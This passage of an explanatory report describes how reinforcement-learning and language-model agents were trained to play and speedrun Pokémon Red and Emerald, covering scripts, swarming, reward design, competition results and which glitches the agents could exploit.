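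They tested the effect of a map of visited places more directly, by training agents for 300,000 steps with and without it. The map raised the number of different positions per episode from 34.2 to 48.1. Pleines and colleagues' agents had a similar map in every version, so their experiment cannot show how much it contributed.

Removing the Start button did no harm in these three tasks, and it stopped the agent from wasting time in menus. But later in the game the player needs that button to teach a Pokémon the move Cut, so an agent without it could never reach the third gym, whatever its rewards.

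## Finishing Pokémon Red with scripts and added rewards

None of the agents trained by Pleines and colleagues learned to use Cut, so none could get into the third gym. In February 2025 David Rubinstein, one of that paper's authors, and several colleagues had an agent that finished the game. They were trying to finish it at any speed, and they gave the agent a lot of help. Scripts played some parts of the game, and extra rewards drew the agent to places where it would not otherwise have stayed.

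### A small network with a view into memory

The agent, like Whidden's, learned with PPO. According to the team's *RL Algorithm and Policy*, its network has about 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes up only 20 megabytes. Training took between seven hours and a week.

Part of the network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information from one decision to the next. The team estimates that an LSTM can retain information for about 1,000 steps at best. If a step lasts 0.4 seconds, as in the experiments by Pleines and colleagues, that is less than seven minutes, so the LSTM can't retain which quests the agent finished an hour ago.

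The program makes up for this by reading the game's memory and giving the agent a list of completed events, the number of the current map, the place where the player would restart after a defeat, and the contents of the bag. Unlike the agents in the ablation experiments, Rubinstein's agent also receives the species, types and moves of its Pokémon. A human player can look up most of this in the menus, but that takes time.

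The extra information doesn't seem to have made the agent fight cleverly. In *Show HN* (2025), the Hacker News thread where the team presented its work, one participant said the agent mostly tries options in battle and picks attacks that do damage.

A training episode lasts for the whole game. *The Environment* describes "mini-episodes" within it. At the end of each one, the program clears its record of the squares, people and signs the agent has seen, but the game continues. The agent can then earn exploration reward for revisiting them. This is useful because the game often sends the player back to earlier towns, but it also lets the agent keep earning reward by touring places it already knows.

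### Swarming

The team trained on many copies of the game at once, and the copies ended up at different points in the game. One might be in the first forest while another was several cities ahead. Their experience varied so much that the policy stopped improving. According to *The Swarm*, the team struggled with this problem for months.

The team solved this by keeping the copies together. Whenever one copy completes a required objective, such as beating Brock, the program saves that copy's state and loads it into all the others. Every copy then continues from the same spot with the same Pokémon and items. The team calls this swarming and credits the idea to Go-Explore, a method that saves promising states and explores from them.

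Swarming also makes progress far less dependent on luck. If each of 100 copies has a 5% chance of getting past an obstacle within an hour, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. With ten such obstacles in a row and an hour for each, the swarm gets through all ten about 94% of the time, while a single copy would do so about once in ten trillion attempts. Yosh's agent benefited in a similar way on A01 when it practised one section at a time.

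A game won during swarming is therefore a chain of successful stretches, which different copies may have played. Each stretch starts exactly where the last one ended, so the chain is a valid playthrough, but speedrunners would class it as tool-assisted because it relies on saved states. The team acknowledges that agents trained this way may not generalize, so the program clears its saved states after each win and the copies have to work through the game again.

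Swarming probably also influences the route. When one copy reaches the next objective, the program loads its state into all the others, whatever condition its party is in. If one copy spends ten minutes training a Pokémon that would save half an hour later, and another goes straight to the objective, the program discards that training. Speedrun routes often spend time early to save more later, as with the early fight that teaches Squirtle Bubble in time for Brock.

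### What the scripts decided

A player can get permanently stuck in Pokémon Red. About halfway through, it costs 500 in the game's currency to enter the Safari Zone, a park that holds two things needed to continue. According to The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Pokémon Red and Blue*, the game becomes unwinnable if the player's money, saleable items and remaining prize money from trainers total less than 500, unless the party has a Meowth with a move that earns money. A player can also fill the bag and have no room for an essential item. The team wrote scripts partly to prevent such dead ends.

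The table lists the interventions that remained when the team published its account.

| Intervention | What the agent no longer had to decide or learn |
|---|---|
| Start after the parcel errand, with Bulbasaur or Charmander | The opening of the game and the choice of first Pokémon |
| Unlimited money | What to buy or sell, and when to fight for prize money |
| Disposal of all non-key items when the bag is full | Which items to keep |
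| Teaching Surf and using it outside battle | Which Pokémon should learn it, and how to cross water |
| Teaching Strength and solving the puzzles that need it | How to push boulders into place |
| Playing the Poké Flute | How to wake the Snorlax that block two roads |
| Using Flash | Whether to light up a dark cave |
| Blocking the exit from Indigo Plateau | Whether to leave before the final battles |

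The fixed start rules out the speedrunners' opening. Runners take Squirtle, which can't learn Cut, so they have to catch another Pokémon that can. The team chose a starter that could learn Cut. It also planned for the agent to accept a Lapras, a water Pokémon the player receives as a gift in the Silph Co. building, and had the script teach Lapras Surf and Strength.

Unlimited money makes at least one known bug useless. The vending machines in Celadon City check only whether the player can afford the cheapest drink, so a player short of money can buy a more expensive one. The disposal script could hurt a fast run more, because an agent that had saved items for the last battles would lose them all as soon as its bag filled.

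The team's own list of required moves does not include Flash, so a runner who knows the dark cave well enough can save time by leaving it dark. The script decided for the agent whether to use Flash. The agent presumably had an incentive to leave Indigo Plateau, where the player faces the last five opponents, because it had been rewarded throughout the game for walking to new places.

The team says it tried to script only tasks that depend on human intuition or are not really a core part of Pokémon. For example, a person can guess what the move Surf does from its name, but the agent can't read. The team thinks it could probably remove some scripts, especially those for Surf and the Poké Flute, after more experiments with the rewards.

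Earlier versions of the program taught the agent's Pokémon Cut and used it automatically, raised the Pokémon's stats to the maximum, and turned off wild battles. They also operated the lifts and put drinks in the player's bag at the Celadon department store, because the player must give one to a guard further on to get past.

Cut is the most important of these, since the agent now has to open the menu, teach a Pokémon the move and use it on a tree. But the team replaced at least part of the script with rewards. In a Hacker News reply, the team mentions "a lot of the magic" behind getting the agent to teach and use Cut, and the program separately records where the agent used the move successfully and where it failed. By this report's definitions, the creators taught the agent Cut, although the agent now presses the buttons itself.

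In *Results*, the team says it did not yet have a run stable enough to prove that the agent could finish with all the scripts off. It had seen winning runs with each script removed on its own, and concludes that the full task is possible. That is reasonable, but winning without any of the scripts is much harder than winning without one. If removing any one of eight scripts halved the chance of a win, and the effects were independent, removing all eight would reduce the chance to 1/256 of what it had been.

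### Why exploration was not enough

The game gives every road, building and floor a number called a map ID. The team added rewards for entering particular maps because the agent did not spend enough time in the ones that mattered.

The clearest case is the Rocket Hideout, Team Rocket's base beneath an arcade in Celadon City. To complete it, the player has to beat a guard, press a switch hidden behind a poster, cross two floors of tiles that send the player spinning, get a lift key from a gang member, and defeat the gang's leader, Giovanni. The player then receives the Silph Scope, which reveals a ghost in the tower in Lavender Town.

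A Hacker News commenter asked why a reward for new coordinates would not eventually lead the agent to places like the hideout. The team replied that not enough copies of the agent would gather there. Instead, the agent wandered the world collecting exploration reward. With wild battles turned on, the copies ended up in the Lavender tower fighting Gastly, a ghost Pokémon.

Both were bad places to get stuck. The tower is a dead end until the player has the Silph Scope, so an agent that stayed there instead of going to the hideout could never complete its quest. Wandering still earned the reward the team had defined, and the mini-episodes made that reward available again. Suppose the open world has ten times as many walkable squares as the hideout. An agent that has seen most of the hideout then has far more squares to collect outside, even though the item it needs is still inside.

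One participant, apparently from the team, wrote that random inputs did not get the player out of Pallet Town in billions of steps.

### Does the reward contain a walkthrough?

Another Hacker News participant objected that rewards for areas such as Team Rocket's buildings and the Safari Zone "smuggle in" outside knowledge of the game. The team had decided in advance which places mattered, so an agent that follows those rewards has not worked out for itself that it must visit the arcade cellar before the haunted tower.

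The team largely accepted this. It calls the map rewards its least favourite addition in its results, and says it doesn't know how to remove them while the agent can't understand the game's text. It would also like to drop swarming and many of the other rewards based on knowledge of the game, but doubts it could do so without slowing training.

In *Team Rocket*, the team says it concluded that the agent needed either a strong drive to explore the whole world or the ability to read, and it chose exploration. This partly justifies the map rewards, because characters in the game tell a human player where to go next, and the rewards replace some of the information that the agent misses by not reading. But a player still has to work out which place a hint refers to, whereas a reward for entering the right map immediately confirms that the agent has found it.

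The objector suggested using a language model to choose the rewards or do some of the planning. The team agreed that the two approaches could be combined and the rewards simplified. A third participant pointed out that the language model might bring in the same knowledge, since its training data would cover a game as famous as Pokémon Red. A fair test would need a game with new maps and story, for which neither the model nor the agent's creators could have read a guide.

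The map rewards affect what the agent can be said to have discovered, though every serious speedrunner also starts from a route that other people worked out. The team supplied much of the order of play by marking places on the map, and the agent found its own way between and through them. The rewards also make the agent less likely to depart from that order, because it loses the points for any marked place it skips.

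### How fast people finish

The fastest undisputed time without glitches in recent press accounts is 1 hour 44 minutes 3 seconds, according to Dot Esports' *Pokemon Red speedrunner sets incredible world record that may never be beaten*. PokeGuy set it in January 2023. The run beat the previous record by more than a minute, partly by taking risks in the Silph Co. building, according to GamesRadar+'s *The speedrunner that 'killed' Pokemon Red has retired*. GGRecon's *Pokemon speedrunning record holder banned over suspected cheating* reports that another runner, Jadiwi, beat PokeGuy's time later that year but was banned over suspected cheating.

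The skilled players in the experiments by Pleines and colleagues averaged 16,842 decisions to finish the Cerulean City quests. At 0.4 seconds per decision, this is about 1 hour 52 minutes, so PokeGuy finished the entire game in less time than they took to play roughly the first fifth. The comparison is a little unfair to them because their time includes slow text and battle animations that a runner turns off. Rubinstein's team has not published a finishing time for its agent.

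Glitches can shorten the game drastically. One tool-assisted run, which is not a human record, uses a corrupted save to finish Pokémon Red in less than a minute on the game's own clock (TASVideos, 2026).

### Glitches that the controls ruled out

The player corrupts a save by resetting the console at the right moment while the game is writing the file. After restarting, the game can treat the party as if it had far more than six members. The extra members are other parts of the game's memory, so swapping two of them swaps the data stored there. *Submission #7054* (Guevara, 2021) describes a tool-assisted run that uses this to change the number of a neighbouring map. The player then walks off the edge of the current map and arrives in the Hall of Fame, where the game ends. Before this, the run uses related tricks to register all 151 Pokémon. The whole run takes 11 minutes 19 seconds.

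Rubinstein's agent could not have done this no matter how long it trained. It can save the game from the menu, as one of Mudireddy and Patibandla's agents learned to do, but it can't turn the power off. Players can also restart the game by holding A, B, Start and Select together, but the agent presses one button at a time. The swarming program reloads saved states, but these are exact copies of the running game, so they can't produce a half-written save.

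Even with a power switch, the agent would have had little reason to learn the trick, because jumping to the Hall of Fame would forfeit nearly all the rewards for events, levels and exploration along the way. A Mario agent that takes a warp zone similarly loses the reward for the distance it skips.

Item underflow is another way to edit the game's memory. When the player swaps two stacks of the same item in the bag, the game merges them and lowers its item count by one. Normally this can't happen with only one item in the bag, because there is nothing to merge it with. But Guevara explains that a stack of exactly 255 can make the game misread where the item list ends. An ordinary item then takes the place of the "Cancel" entry, and the player can merge two stacks while the item count is only one.

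The first such merge reduces the count from one to zero. The second should reduce it to minus one, but the game stores the count in a single byte that can't be negative, so it wraps round to 255. The player can then scroll far past the end of the bag, where the game treats other data as items, and change that data by swapping or throwing away the "items".

Item underflow requires swapping items, which players do by pressing Select. Pleines and colleagues gave their agent seven buttons but not Select, so it could not trigger the underflow. Rubinstein's agent could not have either if it used the same seven. His team's disposal script would be another obstacle, because it would presumably treat a count of 255 as a full bag and start throwing items away.

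### Glitches that needed too much luck

One glitch that lets the player walk through walls starts in the Safari Zone. After about 500 steps there, a bell rings and the game returns the player to the gate. In the usual version of the glitch, the player enters the park, goes back to the gate, refuses to leave, saves inside the park and resets the console. The save doesn't record that the guard was expecting a player on the way out, so he greets the player as a new visitor. The player can then decline to enter and walk away while the visit is still running.

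If the player takes the 500th step while jumping off a ledge, the game returns them to the gate with the ability to walk through walls. The ability normally ends when they leave the gate, but it lasts if their last remaining Pokémon faints from poison inside the gate, which sends them to a Pokémon Center.

The reset rules out this version for the agent. But according to The Cutting Room Floor, having the whole party faint inside the Safari Zone also starts the glitch in Red and Blue. The agent could in principle have done this, since it needs only the direction buttons and A. The 24 frames between decisions don't prevent it either, because the glitch depends on counting steps, not exact timing.

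It was also extremely unlikely, because the agent would have to lose its party in the park, take its 500th step off a ledge somewhere else, and then have its last Pokémon die of poison in the small gatehouse. Meanwhile, every battle would follow the park's rules, which let the player throw bait, rocks and balls but not attack, so the agent would lose its usual rewards for winning. An agent rewarded for reaching new coordinates would do very well once it could walk through walls, but it would first have to complete the whole sequence by accident.

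The trainer-escape glitch is easier to start. Some trainers challenge the player from the far side of the screen. If the player steps into such a trainer's view and leaves before the trainer walks over, a battle stays pending. One way to leave is to open the menu during a brief window and use a move such as Fly. The agent probably can't do this, because after pressing a direction it waits 24 frames for the player to take a step before it can press Start. By then the trainer has most likely reacted.

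The other way is to lose to a wild Pokémon met on the exact square where the trainer would notice the player, which needs no special timing. If one step in twenty through a cave starts a wild battle, and the agent loses one in twenty of those battles, it would trigger the first half of the glitch about once every 400 times it passed a suitable trainer. Over a week of training on many copies, that could have happened repeatedly without anyone noticing.

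The second half is harder. The game disables the menu until the player fights a different trainer elsewhere, and it freezes permanently if that trainer doesn't have to walk up to the player first. When the player returns to the first area, a wild battle starts and the game removes one character or object from the map. Human players can use this to remove a sleeping Snorlax from the road without the Poké Flute.

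Removing the Snorlax early would benefit Rubinstein's agent only slightly. The player gets the Poké Flute by rescuing a man in the Lavender tower, and according to the team's chart of the game, that rescue also opens the way to essential battles in Silph Co. The agent would therefore still have to go back for the rescue. Swarming would probably erase its progress before then, because another copy of the agent would complete the next required objective in the normal order, and that copy's state would replace its own.

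Human runners make much better use of the same glitch. Glitch City Wiki's *Pokémon Blue any% No Save Corruption speedrun route* describes how the player escapes from a trainer by losing a battle and eventually makes the game execute data as code, which sends the player to the credits. The route requires a particular trainer ID, a number the game assigns at the start of a new game, and runners manipulate the random numbers to get it. Rubinstein's agent always starts from a save made after the parcel errand, when the ID is already set, so it could not have followed this route unless that save happened to have the right ID.

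### A bug within reach

One bug in Pokémon Red would have suited the agent much better. In the Vermilion City gym, two switches are hidden in 15 rubbish bins, and the player has to find the first and then guess where the second is. The designers meant to put the second switch in a bin next to the first, but according to The Cutting Room Floor, a programming mistake often puts it in the top left bin instead. This happens half the time if the first switch was in a corner or one of the three central bins, and a quarter of the time otherwise. A random guess among the other 14 bins would be right only 7% of the time.

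The agent could exploit this with the direction buttons and A, without exact timing. None of the listed scripts solves the puzzle, so the agent has to solve it in every game. Doing so opens the way to the gym leader, so the benefit comes within a minute or so. After enough visits, PPO could well have taught the agent to try the top left bin first, but the team does not report which bins the agent checked.

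## Learning agents in the Pokémon Emerald speedrunning competition

Rubinstein's team wanted an agent that could finish Pokémon Red, however long it took. A 2025 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, instead ranked agents by how fast they could play the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series for the Game Boy Advance. The winning agent beat the first gym leader in 40 minutes 13 seconds. An average human player takes about twice as long, and a top speedrunner takes less than half as long. The agent learned several ways to save time that nobody had programmed into it, but it didn't learn any glitches.

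### Fifteen milestones against the clock

The PokéAgent Challenge had two tracks, one for speedrunning and one for battles between agents. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) report in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that 22 teams made valid speedrunning entries. The course had 15 milestones, from Littleroot Town, where the player starts, to the defeat of Roxanne, the first gym leader. Six teams reached all 15, and the organizers ranked them by time, using the number of actions to break ties.

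The competition was open to anyone, and individuals and small teams did well. Junik Bae, competing alone as Heatz, won. The Hamburg PokéRunners, a team of three, came second, and Anthony Sistilli, also competing alone, came third. Deepest, which came fifth, had members from two Korean universities and a company. Karten and colleagues found that participation was highest during the autumn semester, when students could make an entry part of their coursework.

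The rules of the PokéAgent Challenge allowed any method as long as a neural network chose the final action. Every agent had to play through the organizers' emulator program, which kept a log as a check against cheating. Entrants submitted the log, their code and a video by 15 November 2025. The agent received the picture on the screen and a few facts about its Pokémon, such as their levels and hit points. It did not receive their moves, the contents of the bag or its progress in a puzzle.

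The game also kept running while the agent decided what to do. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, spent 406 hours on Pokémon Blue, the game paused between actions. Kondhalkar (2025) points out in *PokéAgent Challenge (NeurIPS 2025)* that Emerald's battles are turn-based and that standing still carries no penalty in the game. But waiting added to the finishing time, which decided the ranking. Deepest finished in 649 actions, the fewest of any team, but each took an average of 11.5 seconds because its language model was slow to choose. Bae's agent needed 1,608 actions at 1.5 seconds each. The counts are only roughly comparable, because one action can contain several button presses.

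Karten and colleagues also formalize the task as a learning problem, in which the agent earns 1 point for each milestone and the discount factor γ is 1, so later points count as much as earlier ones. Every complete run therefore scores 15, whether it takes 18 minutes or 20 hours. Because the leaderboard rewarded speed and the formal reward did not, entrants had to build an incentive for speed into their training themselves.

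### Scripts as teachers

Bae calls the winning method scripted policy distillation. Distillation here means training a neural network to imitate another program. The method has three stages:

1. A language model splits the route into subgoals, such as walking from Littleroot Town to Route 101 or leaving Professor Birch's laboratory. For each subgoal it also writes a short test that checks whether the agent has reached it.
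2. The language model writes a script that plays each subgoal. If a script fails or runs out of time, the model reads a log of the attempt and rewrites the script or the subgoal.
3. Once every script works reliably, neural networks learn to imitate the scripts and then improve through reinforcement learning.

Scripts could send questions about the picture to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that handles both images and text, to get facts missing from the data the program supplied, such as what a building looks like. A few scripts included a breadth-first search, which finds the shortest path by checking every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. The language model chose what each script should log, so that after a failure it could read a short summary instead of a record of the entire attempt.

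The scripts could not have entered the competition alone because the rules required a neural network to choose the actions. They were also slow, especially when they had to wait for an answer about the picture. The final networks worked from the pixels alone and didn't consult a language model. By contrast, scripts still played parts of Pokémon Red when the agent completed the full game.

Bae trained the networks with DQN, which learns from a store of past play. This store normally starts empty or full of poor attempts, but Bae filled it with successful runs by the scripts so the network could learn from rewards it had not yet earned. During training, the script also chose each action with a probability of 0.1 at first, which Bae gradually lowered to zero.

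A 0.1 probability that the script takes over at each action is enough to free a network that is stuck. If the network keeps walking into a wall, the chance that the script does not take over at all in 20 actions is only 12%. The network still makes nine out of ten decisions itself on average, so it can try something different from the script and learn whether that works better, and by the end it plays alone. Yosh's drift reward for his Trackmania agent was also temporary help, removed once the agent could manage without it.

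The language model gave the agent a lot of knowledge about the game. The model chose the subgoals and their order, and its training data very probably included guides to Emerald. The agent therefore had to find faster ways of following the route to Roxanne rather than discover the route itself.

### How much the networks improved on the scripts

Bae tested the method on two subgoals from the start of the game and counted the steps that each kind of agent needed.

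| Subgoal | Plain reinforcement learning | Script alone | Guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littleroot Town to Route 101 | timed out | 90.15 ± 33.7 | 55.75 ± 12.9 |
| Leaving Birch's laboratory | timed out | 64.40 ± 1.0 | 56.35 ± 1.1 |

Guided training cut the number of steps by 38% on the first subgoal, reaching Route 101, and by 12.5% on the second, leaving the laboratory. At the agent's average pace of 1.5 seconds per action, this would save about 52 and 12 seconds respectively. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations, the smaller saving is more dependable. The laboratory script almost always took 63 to 66 steps, so it probably never finished in as few steps as the network. The Route 101 script varied so much that some of its runs must have been as short as the network's.

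The Hamburg team's agent finished the whole route without scripts, although it was rewarded for many small steps along the way. The two timeouts therefore do not show that an agent needs scripts to play Emerald.

Splitting the route also gave the agent a much stronger incentive to be quick than the Mario and Sonic agents had. When the only reward comes at the end of a short segment, the agent has little left to improve except its speed. For example, if completing a subgoal earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, finishing in 90 steps is worth 0.40 at the start, while finishing in 56 steps is worth 0.57, or 41% more.

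### Time savers that were not in the scripts

Bae lists several ways the trained networks were faster than the scripts they learned from. The table classifies each trick by type and compares it with a common human route through the game.

| What the agent did | Kind of trick | What human runners do |
|---|---|---|
| Took shorter paths | Ordinary efficiency | The same, from memory |
| Ran from wild battles | Ordinary efficiency | Use Repels, items that keep weak wild Pokémon away |
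| Skipped trainers it did not have to fight | Ordinary efficiency | Dodge most trainers but fight a few on purpose |
| Left the nickname screen with Start and A | Menu shortcut | Give the first Pokémon a one-letter name |

Bae did not program any of these into the scripts or describe a special reward for them, so the agent seems to have found them unaided. They were also easy to find. "Run" is one of four options on the battle menu, and it ends most early battles within a few presses, while fighting takes many more. The benefit is almost immediate and doesn't depend on exact timing.

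None of them is a glitch. On the nickname screen, Start moves the cursor to "OK" and A confirms it, as the designers intended. The game first asks whether the player wants to choose a nickname, and answering no skips the screen. An agent that presses A to get through the conversation will answer yes by accident, so the shortcut may only have made up for a small mistake that the agent kept making.

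Human runners sometimes nickname their Pokémon because the game prints a one-letter name faster than "Mudkip", and over a full playthrough this saves more time than typing the name takes. CasualPokePlayer (2026) leaves the Pokémon without a nickname in the very short tool-assisted Emerald run described in *Submission #10402*, because its name appears too few times to make up for the typing. A run to the first gym falls somewhere between these two cases. Bae's agent had no way to compare the time spent with the time saved, because the typing happens within the laboratory subgoal and the savings come after it.

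The human route avoids most trainers, but the runner chooses to fight one on Route 102 and two more in Roxanne's gym, presumably to gain levels before facing her. An agent trained on one subgoal at a time has no reason to start a fight that will help it twenty minutes later, unless the script for that subgoal already includes the fight. Bae's agent beat Roxanne, but Bae does not report which trainers it fought.

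It is also unclear how the agent avoided trainers, because Bae mentions only that it skipped unnecessary battles. Some trainers in Emerald turn towards a player who runs near them, so in Petalburg Woods human speedrunners stop running at a particular square and walk past. This trick is more specialized than taking a path outside a trainer's view, and would be a more impressive discovery for the agent.

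### Hamburg PokéRunners and the penalties that failed

The Hamburg PokéRunners (Benedikt Schink, Arian Urdu and Matin Urdu) finished in 1 hour 14 minutes 43 seconds with a more conventional agent. They trained it with PPO and gave it an LSTM for memory, as Rubinstein's team did for Pokémon Red. The network received a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale image, the name of the current area and the player's coordinates in it. The name was necessary because each area has its own coordinates, so the same pair can refer to a spot in a town or in a forest.

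The agent also received a list of 38 zeros and ones that recorded which milestones it had passed and which areas and Pokémon Centers it had reached. It could use this list to work out what to do next. This is important in the opening of Emerald, where the player walks north to meet a rival and then returns to the laboratory along the same road. The picture is the same in both directions, but the list changes after the meeting, so the agent can tell which way to go. According to the team, the list also made the agent much less likely to forget earlier parts of the route as it learned later ones.

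The team rewarded the agent for milestones, new areas, new coordinates, badges, money, healing, levels and attacks that did damage. They also tried penalties, including one for every step to make the agent hurry. Every penalty made the agent worse. It fell back on safe behaviour and stopped making progress, so the team kept only the positive rewards.

A step penalty affects an agent's choices only if its behaviour can change the length of the episode. If every episode has the same length, the agent loses the same number of points whether it explores or stands still. But suppose the program ends an attempt after 500 steps without progress and deducts 0.01 points per step. An agent that stands still loses 5 points. One that explores for 2,000 steps loses 20, and if it collects only 8 points of reward on the way, it ends up with −12. It would score higher by standing still, although a skilled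 agent would do better than both by finishing quickly.

This may not be what happened in Hamburg, because the team does not say how its episodes ended or how large the penalties were. Penalties for particular mistakes, such as losing a battle, could also have taught the agent to avoid battles, as Whidden's agent avoided Pokémon Centers. Mild penalties can work, as Mudireddy and Patibandla's did against walking in circles.

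The positive rewards gave the Hamburg agent little reason to save time in the ways that Bae's agent did. Battling a trainer earns reward for each damaging attack, for the money and levels gained by winning, and for healing afterwards. An agent that skips the trainer loses these rewards and gains only an earlier start on the next part of the route. This may explain some of the gap of 34 and a half minutes between the two teams, but their methods differ in too many ways to tell how much. The team does not report whether its agent skipped battles or used any menu shortcuts.

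The Hamburg team also had limited computing power. It could not train one large network for the whole route, so it trained several smaller ones and switched between them during the run. It tried to save work by starting new networks from trained ones, but this mostly helped with basic walking.

### No repeatable luck

Whidden's agent could repeat its lucky catch because its game started and ran identically every time. An agent in the competition could not rely on this. The Hamburg team found that the delay between the agent's decision and the game's response varied from run to run, much like the random delays OpenAI added to Sonic.

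Emerald is particularly sensitive to such delays. According to CasualPokePlayer, the game sets the starting value of its random number generator when the player chooses a name. The value comes from a timer that counts every processor cycle, so pressing the button one frame later gives a different value. Even human runners who practise getting a Mudkip with good statistics can expect to hit a chosen frame in at most about one attempt in ten.

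The Hamburg agent learned to cope with the delays instead. It sometimes walked a square too far or stopped a square short, then corrected its position. An agent that had memorized a fixed list of button presses would have failed at the first such mistake. Correcting mistakes takes time, though, so speedrunners try to avoid making them.

### The distance to human runners

The table lists the main results in order. The human times and the organizers' result come from Karten and colleagues' March 2026 paper.

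| Player | Method | Time to the first gym | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | Practised route | 18 minutes | published March 2026 |
| Heatz | Scripts, imitation and DQN | 40:13 | November 2025 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | PPO | 1:14:43 | November 2025 |
| Average human players | Ordinary play | 1:22:05 | published March 2026 |
| Anthonys | Language model with pathfinding | 1:29:17 | November 2025 |
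| Deepest | Language model with a guidebook | 2:04:29 | November 2025 |
| Organizers' fastest agent | Gemini 3 Flash with several tools | about 2:24:00 on average | published March 2026 |

Both teams that used reinforcement learning beat the average human, and no team that relied on a language model during the run did. The language models often chose well but took too long, because the game kept running while they computed. They also needed a lot of help. Sistilli's program worked out paths from a map of the squares the player could walk on. Deepest's guidebook included an instruction to choose Mudkip, whose water attacks are strong against Roxanne's rock Pokémon, so the model did not have to work out that its first Pokémon would matter at the gym.

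With a human time of 18 minutes, the winning run was not close to optimal, although Bae describes about 40 minutes as the time that optimal play would take. Some of the 22-minute gap may come from the agent's pace, since it acted only once every 1.5 seconds on average and a human can press buttons much faster to get through dialogue. Human runners also start with fast text and no battle animations, and the published accounts of the winning run do not mention either setting. Karten and colleagues attribute the gap more generally to navigation, avoiding obstacles and the order of objectives.

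### What the milestones ruled out

The milestones work like the checkpoints in Trackmania. An agent may take any path between them, so it can save time by avoiding a trainer or taking a shorter road. It cannot gain from a trick that skips a milestone, because the organizers rank completion ahead of speed.

The fastest known way to finish Emerald is CasualPokePlayer's tool-assisted run, submitted to TASVideos on 1 May 2026. It takes 8 minutes 35 seconds, less than half the time the top human needed to reach the first gym. Because it never fights Roxanne, the run would have counted as incomplete in the competition and ranked below Deepest's two-hour run.

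As in Pokémon Red, the player corrupts the save with a well-timed reset. Emerald writes the file in 14 pieces, and a reset between two of them leaves it partly old and partly new. In this run, one storage slot ends up with a new Pokémon's identification numbers and no other data. The game uses those numbers to decode the empty data, which produces an invalid Pokémon whose name is too long for the space the game allows. When the player looks at it in storage, the name overflows that space and changes the address of the code that runs when the player picks up a Pokémon. As a result, the game treats the names of the storage boxes as code, and the player has chosen names that send the game straight to its ending.

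An agent in the competition probably could not have performed this glitch even if the milestones had allowed it. One of the resets has to happen partway through a frame, which a program that only presses buttons cannot do. The milestones also gave agents no reason to try it, and they would give no reason to try a simpler glitch that skipped a required place without a reset.

Bae's method narrowed the choice further. The agent had to pass a test for each subgoal before going on to the next. If the language model chose a subgoal at a place that a faster route would avoid, the agent could never learn that route. It could only learn to reach that place more quickly. Yosh's practice on separate sections of A01 carried a related risk.

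### Later results in 2026

Bae's 40:13 from November 2025 still appears to be the fastest published run by an agent on this course. The organizers turned the competition into a permanent benchmark in March 2026, and researchers can now run the speedrunning test on their own computers. But most later work has measured how far agents get rather than how soon they reach Roxanne.

*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald*, a Princeton thesis from April 2026, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24-hour runs. It compared tools and instructions written by experts with ones the model revised during play. The model's versions were at least as efficient for about the first 80% of the benchmark. Reusing tools from an earlier run sped up the early game by up to 20%. The competition's organizers have since built their public code around a related method.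 The same program now also runs Pokémon Red, according to *Continual harness*, Gitpedia's copy of the code's documentation.

*ASH* (Schneider, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) describes a learning agent that searches internet videos for similar scenes whenever it gets stuck. It works out which buttons the players in the videos probably pressed and trains on those. In eight hours it reached an average of 11.2 out of 12 milestones in Emerald, compared with 9.3 for the best alternative. This result can't be ranked against Bae's time because it measures progress, and the milestones are different from the competition's 15. The agent could in principle learn a speedrunner's tricks from a video, but it would be copying them rather than discovering them.

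The most recent comparison with human speedrunners, reported by Fujinuma and colleagues in October 2026, used Pokémon Blue instead of Emerald. The language model Opus 5 earned the first badge after 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or just over 11 minutes. GPT-5.6-sol needed 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140, while Kimi K3 stalled around the point where the player receives the Pokédex, well before the first gym. Opus 5 was about four times slower than the human record, not counting its thinking time. Bae's agent was about 2.2 times slower than the top human in Emerald, with the clock running throughout.
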